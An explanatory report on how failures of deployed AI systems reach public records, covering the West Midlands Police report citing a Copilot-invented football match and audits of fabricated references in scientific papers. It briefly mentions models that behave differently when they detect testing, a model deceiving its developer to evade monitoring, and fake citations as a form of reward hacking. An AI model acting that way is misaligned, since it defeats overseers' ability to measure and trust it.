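# Corrections, retractions, recalls and incident reports as evidence of failures in deployed AI

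## How a failure of a deployed AI system becomes a public record

Some of the mistakes AI systems make after release are publicly recorded in corrected articles, retracted papers, court orders, product recalls or incident databases. Regulators and researchers would like to use these records, and especially counts of them, to oversee AI. The usefulness of a count depends on how an error in a system's output becomes a public record.

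In October 2025 West Midlands Police sent a written report to Birmingham's safety advisory group, a council-led body that advises on crowd safety at large events. The report dealt with the risk of admitting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match, and cited a November 2023 game between the club and West Ham that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable told Parliament that the reference to this game came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026).

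Post-deployment oversight means watching an AI system in use and acting on the findings. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement made after a system is at least partly in operation. It gives several reasons why tests before release cannot replace monitoring. Developers run those tests in controlled settings, while users enter inputs that nobody tried. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, so a passed test is only a sample. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they are not. A model is also usually part of a larger product that includes search tools, filters and people.

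That last reason matters most for the invented match. A test could measure how often Copilot makes up a football fixture, but it could hardly have shown that an officer would put one in a report to a public body, or that parts of that report would bypass the force's own intelligence unit, as the chief inspector of constabulary found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

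Older industries have formal channels for reporting failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how government monitoring in other fields collects reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. This is called adverse event reporting in medicine and incident reporting in transport. AI has only fragments of such a system, so overseers rely on whatever information happens to become public.

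### The kinds of record

Here, a public record means any published notice that something went wrong. Six kinds matter for AI, and they differ in who can issue them and how serious a failure must be to warrant one.

| Record | Who can issue it | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction (erratum): a notice that fixes an error and leaves the work standing | The journal, news outlet, firm or agency that published the work | The publisher accepts that the error is real and worth a notice |
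| Retraction: a notice that readers should no longer rely on a work | The publisher, with or without the authors' agreement | The fault undermines the work as a whole |
| Court order: a judge's written ruling | A judge | Someone has put faulty material before the court, and the judge chooses to respond in writing |
| Recall: a manufacturer's action to fix or remove a product, for software often an update | The manufacturer, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | The product is defective or breaks safety rules |
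| Withdrawal: an organisation takes a system, feature or document out of use | The developer, or the organisation using the system | Usually the organisation's own judgement |
| Incident report: an account of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm | Companies, to a regulator; often anyone, to a public database | Depends on the regulator or database |

Corrections and retractions apply to published works, so they can record an AI error only if it appeared in one. Recalls apply to products. A single recall may follow one crash or hundreds, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of the number of failures.

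Incident reports have the least settled threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a monitor of AI incidents, requires that the system's development, use or malfunction actually led to harm, directly or indirectly. It counts harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities and the environment. A third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, includes potential harm but defines an incident as an event that "becomes public".

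Legal thresholds are higher. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition as SB 53.

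The invented football match easily meets the AI Incident Database's threshold for an incident. It meets the OECD's if one accepts that the error harmed a community, and it falls far short of California's. Meeting a legal threshold would not by itself create a public record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither the EU's rules nor the two American laws oblige authorities to publish the reports they receive.

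### From failure to record

A failure appears in a catalogue only after the system fails and people notice the failure, work out that AI was the source, disclose it, and file the disclosure where others can find it. The West Midlands case passed all five steps, though it nearly stopped at one of them.

The failure is hard to date. The police report was dated 24 October 2025, but an assistant chief constable suggested to MPs that the search result had already been brought into an early planning meeting. The first public doubts were about other parts of the report. On 23 November *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of its intelligence, and the next day the policing minister, Jones (2025), asked the force where that intelligence came from. Jones's letter singles out the account of disorder in Amsterdam and does not mention West Ham. By 6 January 2026 the force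 had accepted that the West Ham match was fictional. The time between a failure and someone noticing it is the **detection lag**, which here was some weeks.

**Attribution** is the judgement that an error came from an AI system and not from a person or another cause. The transcript in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) contains a mistaken attribution. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, agreed that the match was an error and had apologised for it, but told MPs that the force did not use AI and that one officer had done one Google search. The chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function. Guildford said he had been told it was just a search. The question mattered because search engines now place AI-written answers above their ordinary results, and the user may not remember which supplied a fact. If the matter had ended there, the public record would have shown a careless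 officer and no involvement of AI.

The matter continued because an inspection was under way. Someone at the force told Cooke's inspectors "in clear terms" that the match came from a Copilot search, and described it as an AI hallucination, the usual term for invented output that reads like fact. Guildford then told the committee in a letter, quoted by the technology site Gizmodo, that he had learned of this "on Friday afternoon". The committee published the letter on 14 January. The time from noticing a failure to its appearance in a public record is the **disclosure lag**. The two lags together came to 82 days, counted from the date of the police report to the first official document that named AI as the source.

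Finally, two databases catalogued the case. The AI Incident Database filed it as Incident 1400 and dated it 24 October 2025. The OECD's monitor has an entry titled *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), dated 4 March 2026. Its AI-written summary states as fact that the false information led to the ban on Maccabi supporters, but Cooke left that open. In Cooke's chronology, the advisory group first advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before the written report, and the police briefing that day did not mention the match. Cooke does think the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, so the error may have played some part.

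Some figures exist on how failures are noticed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 verifiable public incidents and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Infrastructure failures were detected within minutes or hours. In the slowest class, detection took months, and all five real incidents were silent. Because all 36 incidents had become public, the sample cannot include failures that nobody noticed, so 53% probably understates how often no alert fires. Sidhu and colleagues cite a separate analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

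It also seems to matter who notices the failure. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, coded entries in the AI Incident Database from 2020 to 2026 against the duties that three governance frameworks impose after release. Of the incidents caught by internal monitoring, 87.5% showed compliance with the EU AI Act's provisions, compared with 5.3% of those caught by outsiders. Part of that gap is circular, because the Act requires monitoring. The comparison still suggests that when outsiders find the failure, there is often little sign that the operator was monitoring the system.

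Incident catalogues also miss cases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared June 2026 snapshots of the AIAAIC Repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records). One had 20 incidents with the word "agent" in the title and the other had 16, and only six of these incidents appeared in both. The sample is tiny, but two catalogues that each held most of the publicly known cases would overlap far more.

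Attribution and disclosure are harder to measure. A failure that nobody attributes to the AI system looks like human error to outsiders, and they can't see a failure that nobody discloses.

### The arithmetic of a count

The chain can be written as a product:

expected records = exposure × failure rate × P(noticed) × P(attributed) × P(disclosed) × P(catalogued)

**Exposure** is how much people use the system, measured in a suitable unit such as miles driven, papers written, patients scanned or conversations held. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Each probability applies only to the failures that passed the previous step, so P(attributed) is the share of *noticed* failures that someone traces to AI. The product of the four probabilities is the **capture rate**, the share of actual failures that end up in a given public record. This rate varies by type of record.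 For a journal's corrections, the last step does not apply because the notice is itself the record.

Take two systems with the same amount of use, and suppose for simplicity that every disclosed failure gets catalogued.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures | 100 | 300 |
| Noticed | 50%, leaving 50 | 10%, leaving 30 |
| Attributed to AI | 80%, leaving 40 | 50%, leaving 15 |
| Disclosed | 50%, leaving 20 | 20%, leaving 3 |
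| Capture rate | 20% | 1% |

System B fails three times as often as System A but has less than a sixth as many records. Ranking the two by number of records would make System B look safer and would in effect penalize System A's operator for looking harder for failures and disclosing them more often. Dividing each count by its capture rate, the share of failures that become records, gives the true figures (20 ÷ 0.20 = 100 and 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300), but outsiders seldom know the capture rate and have to estimate it from incomplete data.

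The result is also very sensitive to the weakest step. If System B's operator installs better monitoring and notices 40% of failures instead of 10%, the expected count rises from 3 to 12, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

The two lags spread the records over time. The records that appear in a given month come from failures in that month and in many earlier ones, each month's failures contributing according to the share of records that take that long to surface:

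records in month *t* = sum over months *s* up to *t* of (failures in *s* × capture rate × share of records with a total lag of *t* − *s*)

Suppose a system fails 100 times every month, a fifth of the failures eventually reach a record, and a quarter of those records appear within the month. The latest month will then show 5 records where the older months show close to 20. A chart arranged by date of failure will slope down at its right-hand edge however steady the system is. The size of this effect varies a great deal by subject. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. For deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, the median delay since 2021 was one day. (A mean is more easily dragged up by a few very late reports than a median is,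 so the real contrast may be smaller.)

The formula also depends on each failure producing one record, which does not always happen. The West Ham match led to a letter to MPs, an inspector's letter and entries in two catalogues. Conversely, Mengesha and colleagues note that some entries in the AI Incident Database each represent hundreds of instances of a harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many is an open problem.

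### Why a rising count is ambiguous

If the number of records for a type of system doubles in a year, the system may be failing more often per use. People may also be using it twice as much, getting better at spotting its errors, or growing more willing to report them. Mengesha et al. and Abraham et al., whose teams share several members, both separate the failure rate from exposure and from a general propensity to report. Splitting that propensity into detection and willingness is useful because better monitoring improves detection and different incentives increase willingness.

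Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging a user in the United States or failing to discourage them, and compared this with the number of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. To estimate the real number, they started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They scaled this to American users of all chatbots and applied OpenAI's figures for the share of undesired responses, which fell from roughly 60% to 8% as newer models arrived. They estimated that there were 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, the total number of conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million.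 The database count therefore rose sixfold, while the estimated harm rose by about two thirds and the rate of harm per conversation fell by almost half.

These are rough numbers. The method assumes that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and OpenAI measured its undesired responses on deliberately challenging conversations, which probably inflates both totals. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per use had fallen and about a 10% chance that both use and harm per use had risen. The rest could not be classified. The database entries alone gave no basis for guessing that the rate was falling.

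Self-driving cars offer a firmer denominator for incident rates, because California requires companies that test them to report their mileage. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed essentially flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while the rate per million autonomous miles drifted down. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence of growing safety, but it shows how the number of incidents can stay level while the rate changes.

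### Three uses of a record

People can use a record to learn that a certain kind of failure exists, to measure how often it happens, or to understand what caused it. These uses have very different requirements, so a record that is good for one can be useless for another.

One real case is enough to justify a warning. After January 2026, every police force in Britain had reason to check whether its officers were copying facts from an AI assistant into official reports, even if this had happened only once. When few failures are recorded, a warning comes later but is still valid. A lack of reports, however, is weak evidence that a system is safe. Abraham and colleagues call the first phase in the life of an AI harm "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn that it reflects the limits of detection and reporting and does not guarantee that the harm is absent.

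Measuring how often failures occur requires knowing the exposure, the capture rate and the lags. Without them, the number of genuine failures on record gives at most a minimum for the true number. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more trustworthy than levels, because a bias that stays constant cancels out when one compares two periods. That condition is hard to meet in AI, where press attention and monitoring tools change quickly. Abraham and colleagues tested how well a press-based count follows events by comparing the AI Incident Database's entries with the reports California requires for every collision involving a self-driving test vehicle. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, close to none, and allowing for late reporting raised it only to 0.20.

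Learning why a system failed requires detail, so one thorough account is more useful than many thin ones. Cooke's team reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. The resulting letter traces the invented match to a search tool. It also reports that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report, and that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case against the visiting fans. A police force could act on these findings, but catalogue entries are rarely so detailed. An investigator would first want to know whether an AI agent needed approval for its actions, whether it ran in the background, and how much it had permission to do, but Wang and colleagues found that incident reports seldom document these details consistently.

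### Why errors in private chats leave no trace

Twelve database entries for an estimated 4 million conversations is a capture rate of about three in a million. If the estimate were ten times too high, the rate would still be about three in a hundred thousand. Six of the entries concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many people at once. When the researchers counted everyone in those composites, their highest figure for 2025 was about 110,000, still under 3% of the estimate.

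A failure in a private chat is likely to be lost at every step on the way to a public record. Usually only one person sees the answer, and that person asked because they did not know it. The developer's automated filters screen for harmful or forbidden content, and a wrong date or an invented football match is neither. The developer may hold a log of the conversation, but reading it raises privacy problems, and Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing logs without consent. Employees also use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. A user who spots the mistake will most likely rephrase the question and carry on. There is no published work to correct or retract, and a single bad answer will rarely meet the threshold for a recall. Catalogues that depend on news coverage will include a chat mainly when it ends in a death or a lawsuit.

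The West Ham match began as an error of this kind, an answer on one officer's screen. It became public because it went into a document that was leaked when newspapers, MPs and inspectors all had reason to check the force's claims.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which users report problems directly and an organisation pools the reports to evaluate the system and act on the results. According to the paper, most existing incident databases and bug-bounty schemes do not do this. Such a mechanism would make errors that users recognise more likely to be disclosed, but would do little to reveal wrong answers that users believed.

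## Corrections and retractions of scientific papers

When a researcher pastes a chatbot's answer into a paper, anyone can check the answer for errors once the paper is published. Most errors are still hard to check, because someone has to find the evidence for a claim and judge whether it fits. Fabricated references, which cite works that do not exist, are easier to check. Auditors can count them across millions of papers, then look up how many of the affected papers carry a correction or retraction. Few other public records allow such a direct estimate of the capture rate.

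### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who researches AI in health care at Columbia University, began looking into fabricated references after nearly publishing one, as Topaz told Lin (2026) in *Is AI Causing a Crisis in Biomedical Research?*, an interview in the Chinese press. Topaz had polished a commentary with a chatbot and checked the references, knowing that chatbots invent sources. The journal's editor still queried one, and it turned out to be a fake that the chatbot had added. Because the editor caught it before publication, the error left no public record.

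In May 2026 Topaz and four colleagues published an audit of such references as a letter in *The Lancet*. They scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers published from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free full-text archive. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. Software looked up each reference by its identifier (the number a database such as PubMed assigns to a paper) and compared the record with the title and other details in the citing paper. Further filters removed likely false alarms from the mismatches, and the software searched four databases for the remaining works. The team classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

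The team found 4,046 fabricated references, spread over 2,810 papers, among the 97.1 million references it could verify. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives 4,406, which looks like two swapped digits.) In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and for the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Of the references the checker flagged, 91% were fabricated.

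Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, an announcement from one author's university, the University of Eastern Finland. This implies that publishers had acted on about 45 papers, or 1.6%.

Some of those 45 papers may have received a notice for an unrelated problem, in which case the rate of notices for fabricated references is even lower. Papers wrongly flagged as having a fake reference need no correction, but allowing for them raises the rate only to about 1.8%.

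Time since publication matters much more. If PubMed Central took in papers at a steady pace, the yearly rates imply roughly 280 affected papers from 2023, 430 from 2024, 1,720 from 2025 and 380 from early 2026. Three quarters of them had been out for less than fourteen months at the time of the audit. *NASEM Urges Journals to Correct Errors Faster* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites Retraction Watch database figures showing that retractions usually come about 2.4 years after publication. If notices arrive at random with that average delay, only about 29% of the notices these papers will ever receive would have appeared by the audit, and the eventual capture rate would be nearer 6%. With an average delay of nine months, it would be a little under 3%. These estimates are rough, but on either assumption the great majority of affected papers would never get a notice.

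The audit also misses fabricated references. Practical Neurology lists among its limitations that the team left out references without PubMed identifiers and that they measured precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the checker finds. The papers contain 126 million references, of which 97.1 million were verified. Fakes are probably over-represented among the remaining 29 million or so, because an invented paper has no identifier of its own. A fabricated reference enters the checked group only if a chatbot, an author or a publisher's software has attached a real paper's number to it.

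### Counting the excess over a baseline

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by not deciding whether any particular reference was fake. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints (papers posted without waiting for peer review) from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

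Their software searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. A second search with cleaned-up titles cut it to 1.54%. The last step was a lookup in Google Scholar.

Some references still had no match. That had always been so, because software garbles titles and catalogues have gaps. The unmatched share was fairly level until late 2022, the time of ChatGPT's release, and then rose. The researchers treat the earlier level as background error and count only the rise:

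fabricated references in month *t* ≈ references in month *t* × (unmatched share in month *t* − unmatched share before language models)

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. That month it came to about 12,700 references, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. Extending the trend to December gives 146,932 for the year.

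The checker's mistakes don't affect the estimate if they are the same every year, because the subtraction removes them. The estimate would be wrong if the background changed, and too high if, for instance, authors after 2022 began citing more blog posts and software documentation that the cleaning step failed to remove. It could also be too low, because the Google Scholar step accepts a title that several papers cite, so a fabricated reference starts to count as real when other authors copy it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication and appear only as citations in other papers. They regard their estimate as a lower bound.

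The two audits' rates for the same archive differ widely. Topaz's team counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. With about 39 verified references per paper, that is 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 27 per 10,000 references.

| Audit | Papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, end of 2025 | about 1.3 |
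| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | 27 |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | 39 |

A difference of a few months cannot explain a twentyfold gap. The 29 million unchecked references probably account for much of it. If so, the 1.6% capture rate covers only the papers whose fake references were easiest for a machine to find, and there is little reason to expect that publishers have corrected the others more often. The excess method cannot show whether they have, because it gives a total without identifying the papers.

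Zhao and colleagues also measured how many fabricated references are stopped before publication. In 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, fabricated references made up 2.2% of all references by August 2025, four and a half times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators do not set out to check reference lists, so they were presumably reacting to other signs of poor work. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated references were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted. The team also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

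Correction counts leave out the errors that moderators, editors and reviewers catch before publication. No correction notice records a rejected manuscript or a reference that an author deletes at an editor's request. Better screening would reduce both the errors in print and the number of later corrections. From outside, that fall in corrections would look the same as publishers losing interest in correcting errors.

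### The audit that withdrew its own result

Automated checks can also go badly wrong. In January 2026 Kemal İlter, of Bakırçay University in Turkey, posted a preprint on 50 papers surveying the research on language models. It reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be traced to a source, and presented this as evidence of widespread hallucination. A reader asked how the 17% related to the paper's own breakdown of errors. In November İlter replaced the preprint with a new version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which withdraws the figure.

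The fault was in how the software read the papers. It extracted references from PDF files, where spaces between words often get lost. When a valid identifier ran into the web address printed after it, the software looked up the two as one string and counted the failed lookup as an invented identifier. It also treated fragments of tables and captions as references, which then could not be found. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

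For the second attempt, İlter took the reference lists from the source files uploaded to arXiv, which avoids the PDF problem, and recorded "not found" separately from "could not check". He then reviewed 326 doubtful references by hand, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts. Thirteen of 9,012 references were fabricated, or 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. Of the 939 citations that the first version had flagged as phantoms, 652 were real works that the new software verified automatically and 208 did not correspond to any reference in the papers. None of the 939 was a fabrication, so the first version had missed every fabricated reference.

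The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats each reference as an independent draw. Eleven of the thirteen fabricated references were in two papers, so a different set of 50 surveys could easily have given half the rate or double it. Given that uncertainty, 14 per 10,000 is reasonably close to the 39 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for arXiv as a whole. The clustering conflicts with their finding that fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers, but 50 papers are too few to show which pattern is typical.

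İlter's automated first pass shows why precision and recall both need measuring. It flagged 49 references as possible fabrications, but only five were fake, a precision of about 10%. It found those five out of 13 fakes in total, a recall of 38%. When only one reference in 700 is fake, even a small error rate on the real ones produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

Most of the fakes it missed had titles that resembled real ones. Nine of the thirteen were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications. One cites the paper on Self-Refine, a method in which a model improves its own answers, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A tool that only checks whether the arXiv number matches a real paper would accept it.

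### Who notices

Fabricated references have come to light in several ways. Retraction Watch reported that a psychologist asked a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in Sheffield for help with a paper, and the librarian could not find its references. Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist, came across a citation whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The citation gave the journal as *Nature*, where the work had never appeared, and its identifier did not lead to the preprint, according to Nature (2026). Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, has also found himself named as the author of a paper that does not exist.

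Researchers falsely named as authors are well placed to spot a fabricated reference, but only if they exist and check who cites them. Zhao and colleagues found that author names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match anybody's publication record. Names that did match tended to belong to researchers with 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A researcher with thousands of citations may not check each new one.

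Publishers sometimes spot fake references themselves. According to *Whose Fault?*, a Chinese article on such retractions (Li and Mei, 2026), the editors of *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, found unverifiable citations in a commentary on the ageing brain. The authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references did not exist. *Science* and its sister journals told the health news site STAT that they already screen references with automated tools and had not found a published paper with fake ones. The publisher PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was still exploring options for such screening.

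These cases cannot show how often each route works, but the Lancet audit gives a better idea of how often they work in combination. Readers, librarians, cited authors and editors had together produced a notice for about one in sixty affected papers.

### How long a retraction takes

*PNAS* published the commentary on 29 September 2025 and retracted it 280 days later, on 6 July 2026. A paper on fertility in Hong Kong with AI-invented references was retracted in December 2025, about two months after publication, and one in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* was retracted after about eight months. All three retractions came far sooner than the usual 2.4 years.

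Short retraction times so far do not show that journals deal with AI errors faster than with others. Fabricated references only became common in print from mid-2024, so any retraction by the summer of 2026 had to come within about two years. An average taken now will be too short because it leaves out slower retractions that have not happened yet, and it will grow as they occur.

The 2.4-year figure also combines the detection lag and the disclosure lag. Outsiders can seldom separate them because journals rarely state when they learned of a problem. In a November 2026 report on corrections and retractions, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, asked journals to disclose that date, as Wen notes.

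The report also sets target times. *Corrections and Retractions*, the National Academies' summary of the report, gives editors four weeks to assess a concern. By week 12 they should have published at least an interim notice or be deciding what to do, and most cases should be over by week 25. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an international body for journals, currently asks only for a "timely" response. The report's targets are counted from when an editor hears of the problem, so meeting them would shorten the disclosure lag but not the detection lag. To shorten the detection lag, the report's committee recommends that journals look for errors themselves, by reviewing their back issues or watching the websites where readers post criticism. It also wants editors to judge whether a paper is reliable separately from any inquiry into misconduct, so that authors can correct an honest mistake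 without the stigma of an accusation.

The report itself soon needed a correction. According to Blizovsky (2026), in the Israeli news article *The US Academies*, the Academies had planned to release it on 19 November but paused it after journalists at *Science* found references that looked fabricated. They reissued it on 24 November. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) gives a milder account of the fault. It says the cited publications were all real and relevant, but some entries had the wrong first names for their authors. Staff had added references during revisions after peer review, when the citation check was already over, and nobody repeated it.

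The Academies did not explain where the wrong names came from. They ran an AI-detection tool over the body of the report and the passages around the faulty references, and it flagged nothing. That is weak evidence about the references themselves, since a person can write a paragraph and have a chatbot format its citations, as happened with the *PNAS* commentary. On İlter's definitions, the wrong names would be errors in the details of real works, not fabrications. The corrected report came out five days after the pause, helped by attention from a major journal's reporters and by a simple remedy.

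### Whether a fabricated reference calls for retraction

A journal that learns of a fabricated reference has to either correct or retract the paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued for retraction in a commentary published with the Lancet audit. They reasoned that authors take responsibility for the whole paper when they put their names to it, and might check their references more carefully if a fake one led to retraction.

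David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that whether to retract or correct a paper with fake references depends on how the paper uses them. Topaz agrees, and thinks a paper should be retracted if its conclusions rest on invented studies, as in a 2025 article on a surgical technique in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fake. If a paper has only one or two fake references and they are incidental, Topaz thinks a correction is more proportionate, since many are probably honest mistakes by people who did not check a tool's output.

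The disagreement is about what a fake reference is evidence of. Resnik and Topaz treat it as missing support for a claim, so its importance depends on how much the paper relied on it. Several researchers commenting on Retraction Watch's article saw it as a sign of how the authors work, because someone who cites a paper that doesn't exist cannot have read it and may have been as careless with the data. That inference has some force, but it is weaker for one fake than for 18, and weaker still if the author cited a real paper and a tool then garbled the entry. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, pointed out that misconduct involves intent, which a reference list alone cannot show.

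The same errors could lead to about eleven times as many retractions, depending on which policy journals follow. Of the 2,810 papers in the Lancet audit, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. Under Bauchner and Rivara's rule, journals would retract all 2,810, apart from the checker's false alarms. If journals followed Topaz and used three fabricated references as a rough sign of a serious case, they would retract 246.

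Practice already varies. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns submissions to their authors if they contain suspect references, and usually rejects them if those references make up more than a small proportion of the total or undermine the manuscript. In the case the Sheffield librarian uncovered, the correction replaced the references and left every claim in the article unchanged. This repairs the reference list but leaves it unclear what the claims were originally based on.

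Publishers also differ in how many fakes they publish. Topaz's team found that one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals, but declined to name it because a raw comparison doesn't account for the number and type of papers each publisher handles. Zhao and colleagues sorted biomedical journals into ten groups by scientific impact and found clearly lower rates in the top group and higher rates in the bottom group, with no steady trend between them. A publisher with many retractions may therefore have weak screening before publication, diligent checks afterwards or a low threshold for retracting, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

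### Papers about AI and errors caused by AI

Searching retraction notices for "artificial intelligence" would turn up papers about AI as well as papers that AI tools damaged. The fertility paper and the *PNAS* commentary belong only to the second group. İlter's preprint is about AI, but an ordinary programming error spoiled its first version. The retracted paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* belongs to both groups. It was about biased algorithms in medicine, and its author, an American high-school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources without checking them. The retraction notice also mentions evidence of manipulated peer review.

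In the *PNAS* case, the authors admitted using Copilot, which establishes that AI was the cause. Without an admission, auditors have to infer the cause. Topaz's team say they cannot establish it from their data, and they name deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts, and that may also use chatbots) as other possible sources. They found two authors who co-wrote 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

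The evidence that AI is responsible is stronger for the literature as a whole. The rise in fabricated references began after chatbots became widely available, and the delay partly fits the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication. Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in arXiv fields where the wording of abstracts suggests heavier use of language models (a correlation of 0.44), and the pattern also held for individual papers. A general decline in care is unlikely to explain this increase, though it might explain a slower one.

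Topaz's team want databases that track research integrity to add a separate category for fabricated references. Anyone could then count them directly, though the category would describe the error without establishing its cause.

### Whether fabricated references are disappearing

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". A Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses change over time supports this idea. Gubailovsky reports in a Russian news item, *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, that nearly half of the weaknesses the study tracked had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and that the newest models almost never invented references.

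Other tests are less encouraging. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses contained a fabricated reference, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The test included both small and flagship models, all without web search, which may account for much of the difference from the Stanford result. With web search, a model can look up a paper instead of reconstructing it from memory. But researchers do not always use the newest model with search on, so the rate in practice depends on their habits as well as the technology.

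Models may also fabricate citations because of how developers train them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts that newer models fabricate less, but points out that training often rewards answers that look well supported. An invented citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it.

The latest counts show no decline in fabricated references in published papers. The highest rate in the Lancet audit is for early 2026, the last period it covers. Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, checked the proceedings of a large computing education conference and confirmed 3 fabricated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one. But most of these papers were written in 2025 or earlier, so they reflect older models. If the newest models no longer fabricate references, reference lists should start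 to improve in papers published during 2027.

Retractions typically lag publication by 2.4 years, so many notices for papers from 2025 would arrive in 2027 and 2028, and the number could keep rising well after authors stopped adding fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabricated references already in print do not go away when the models improve.

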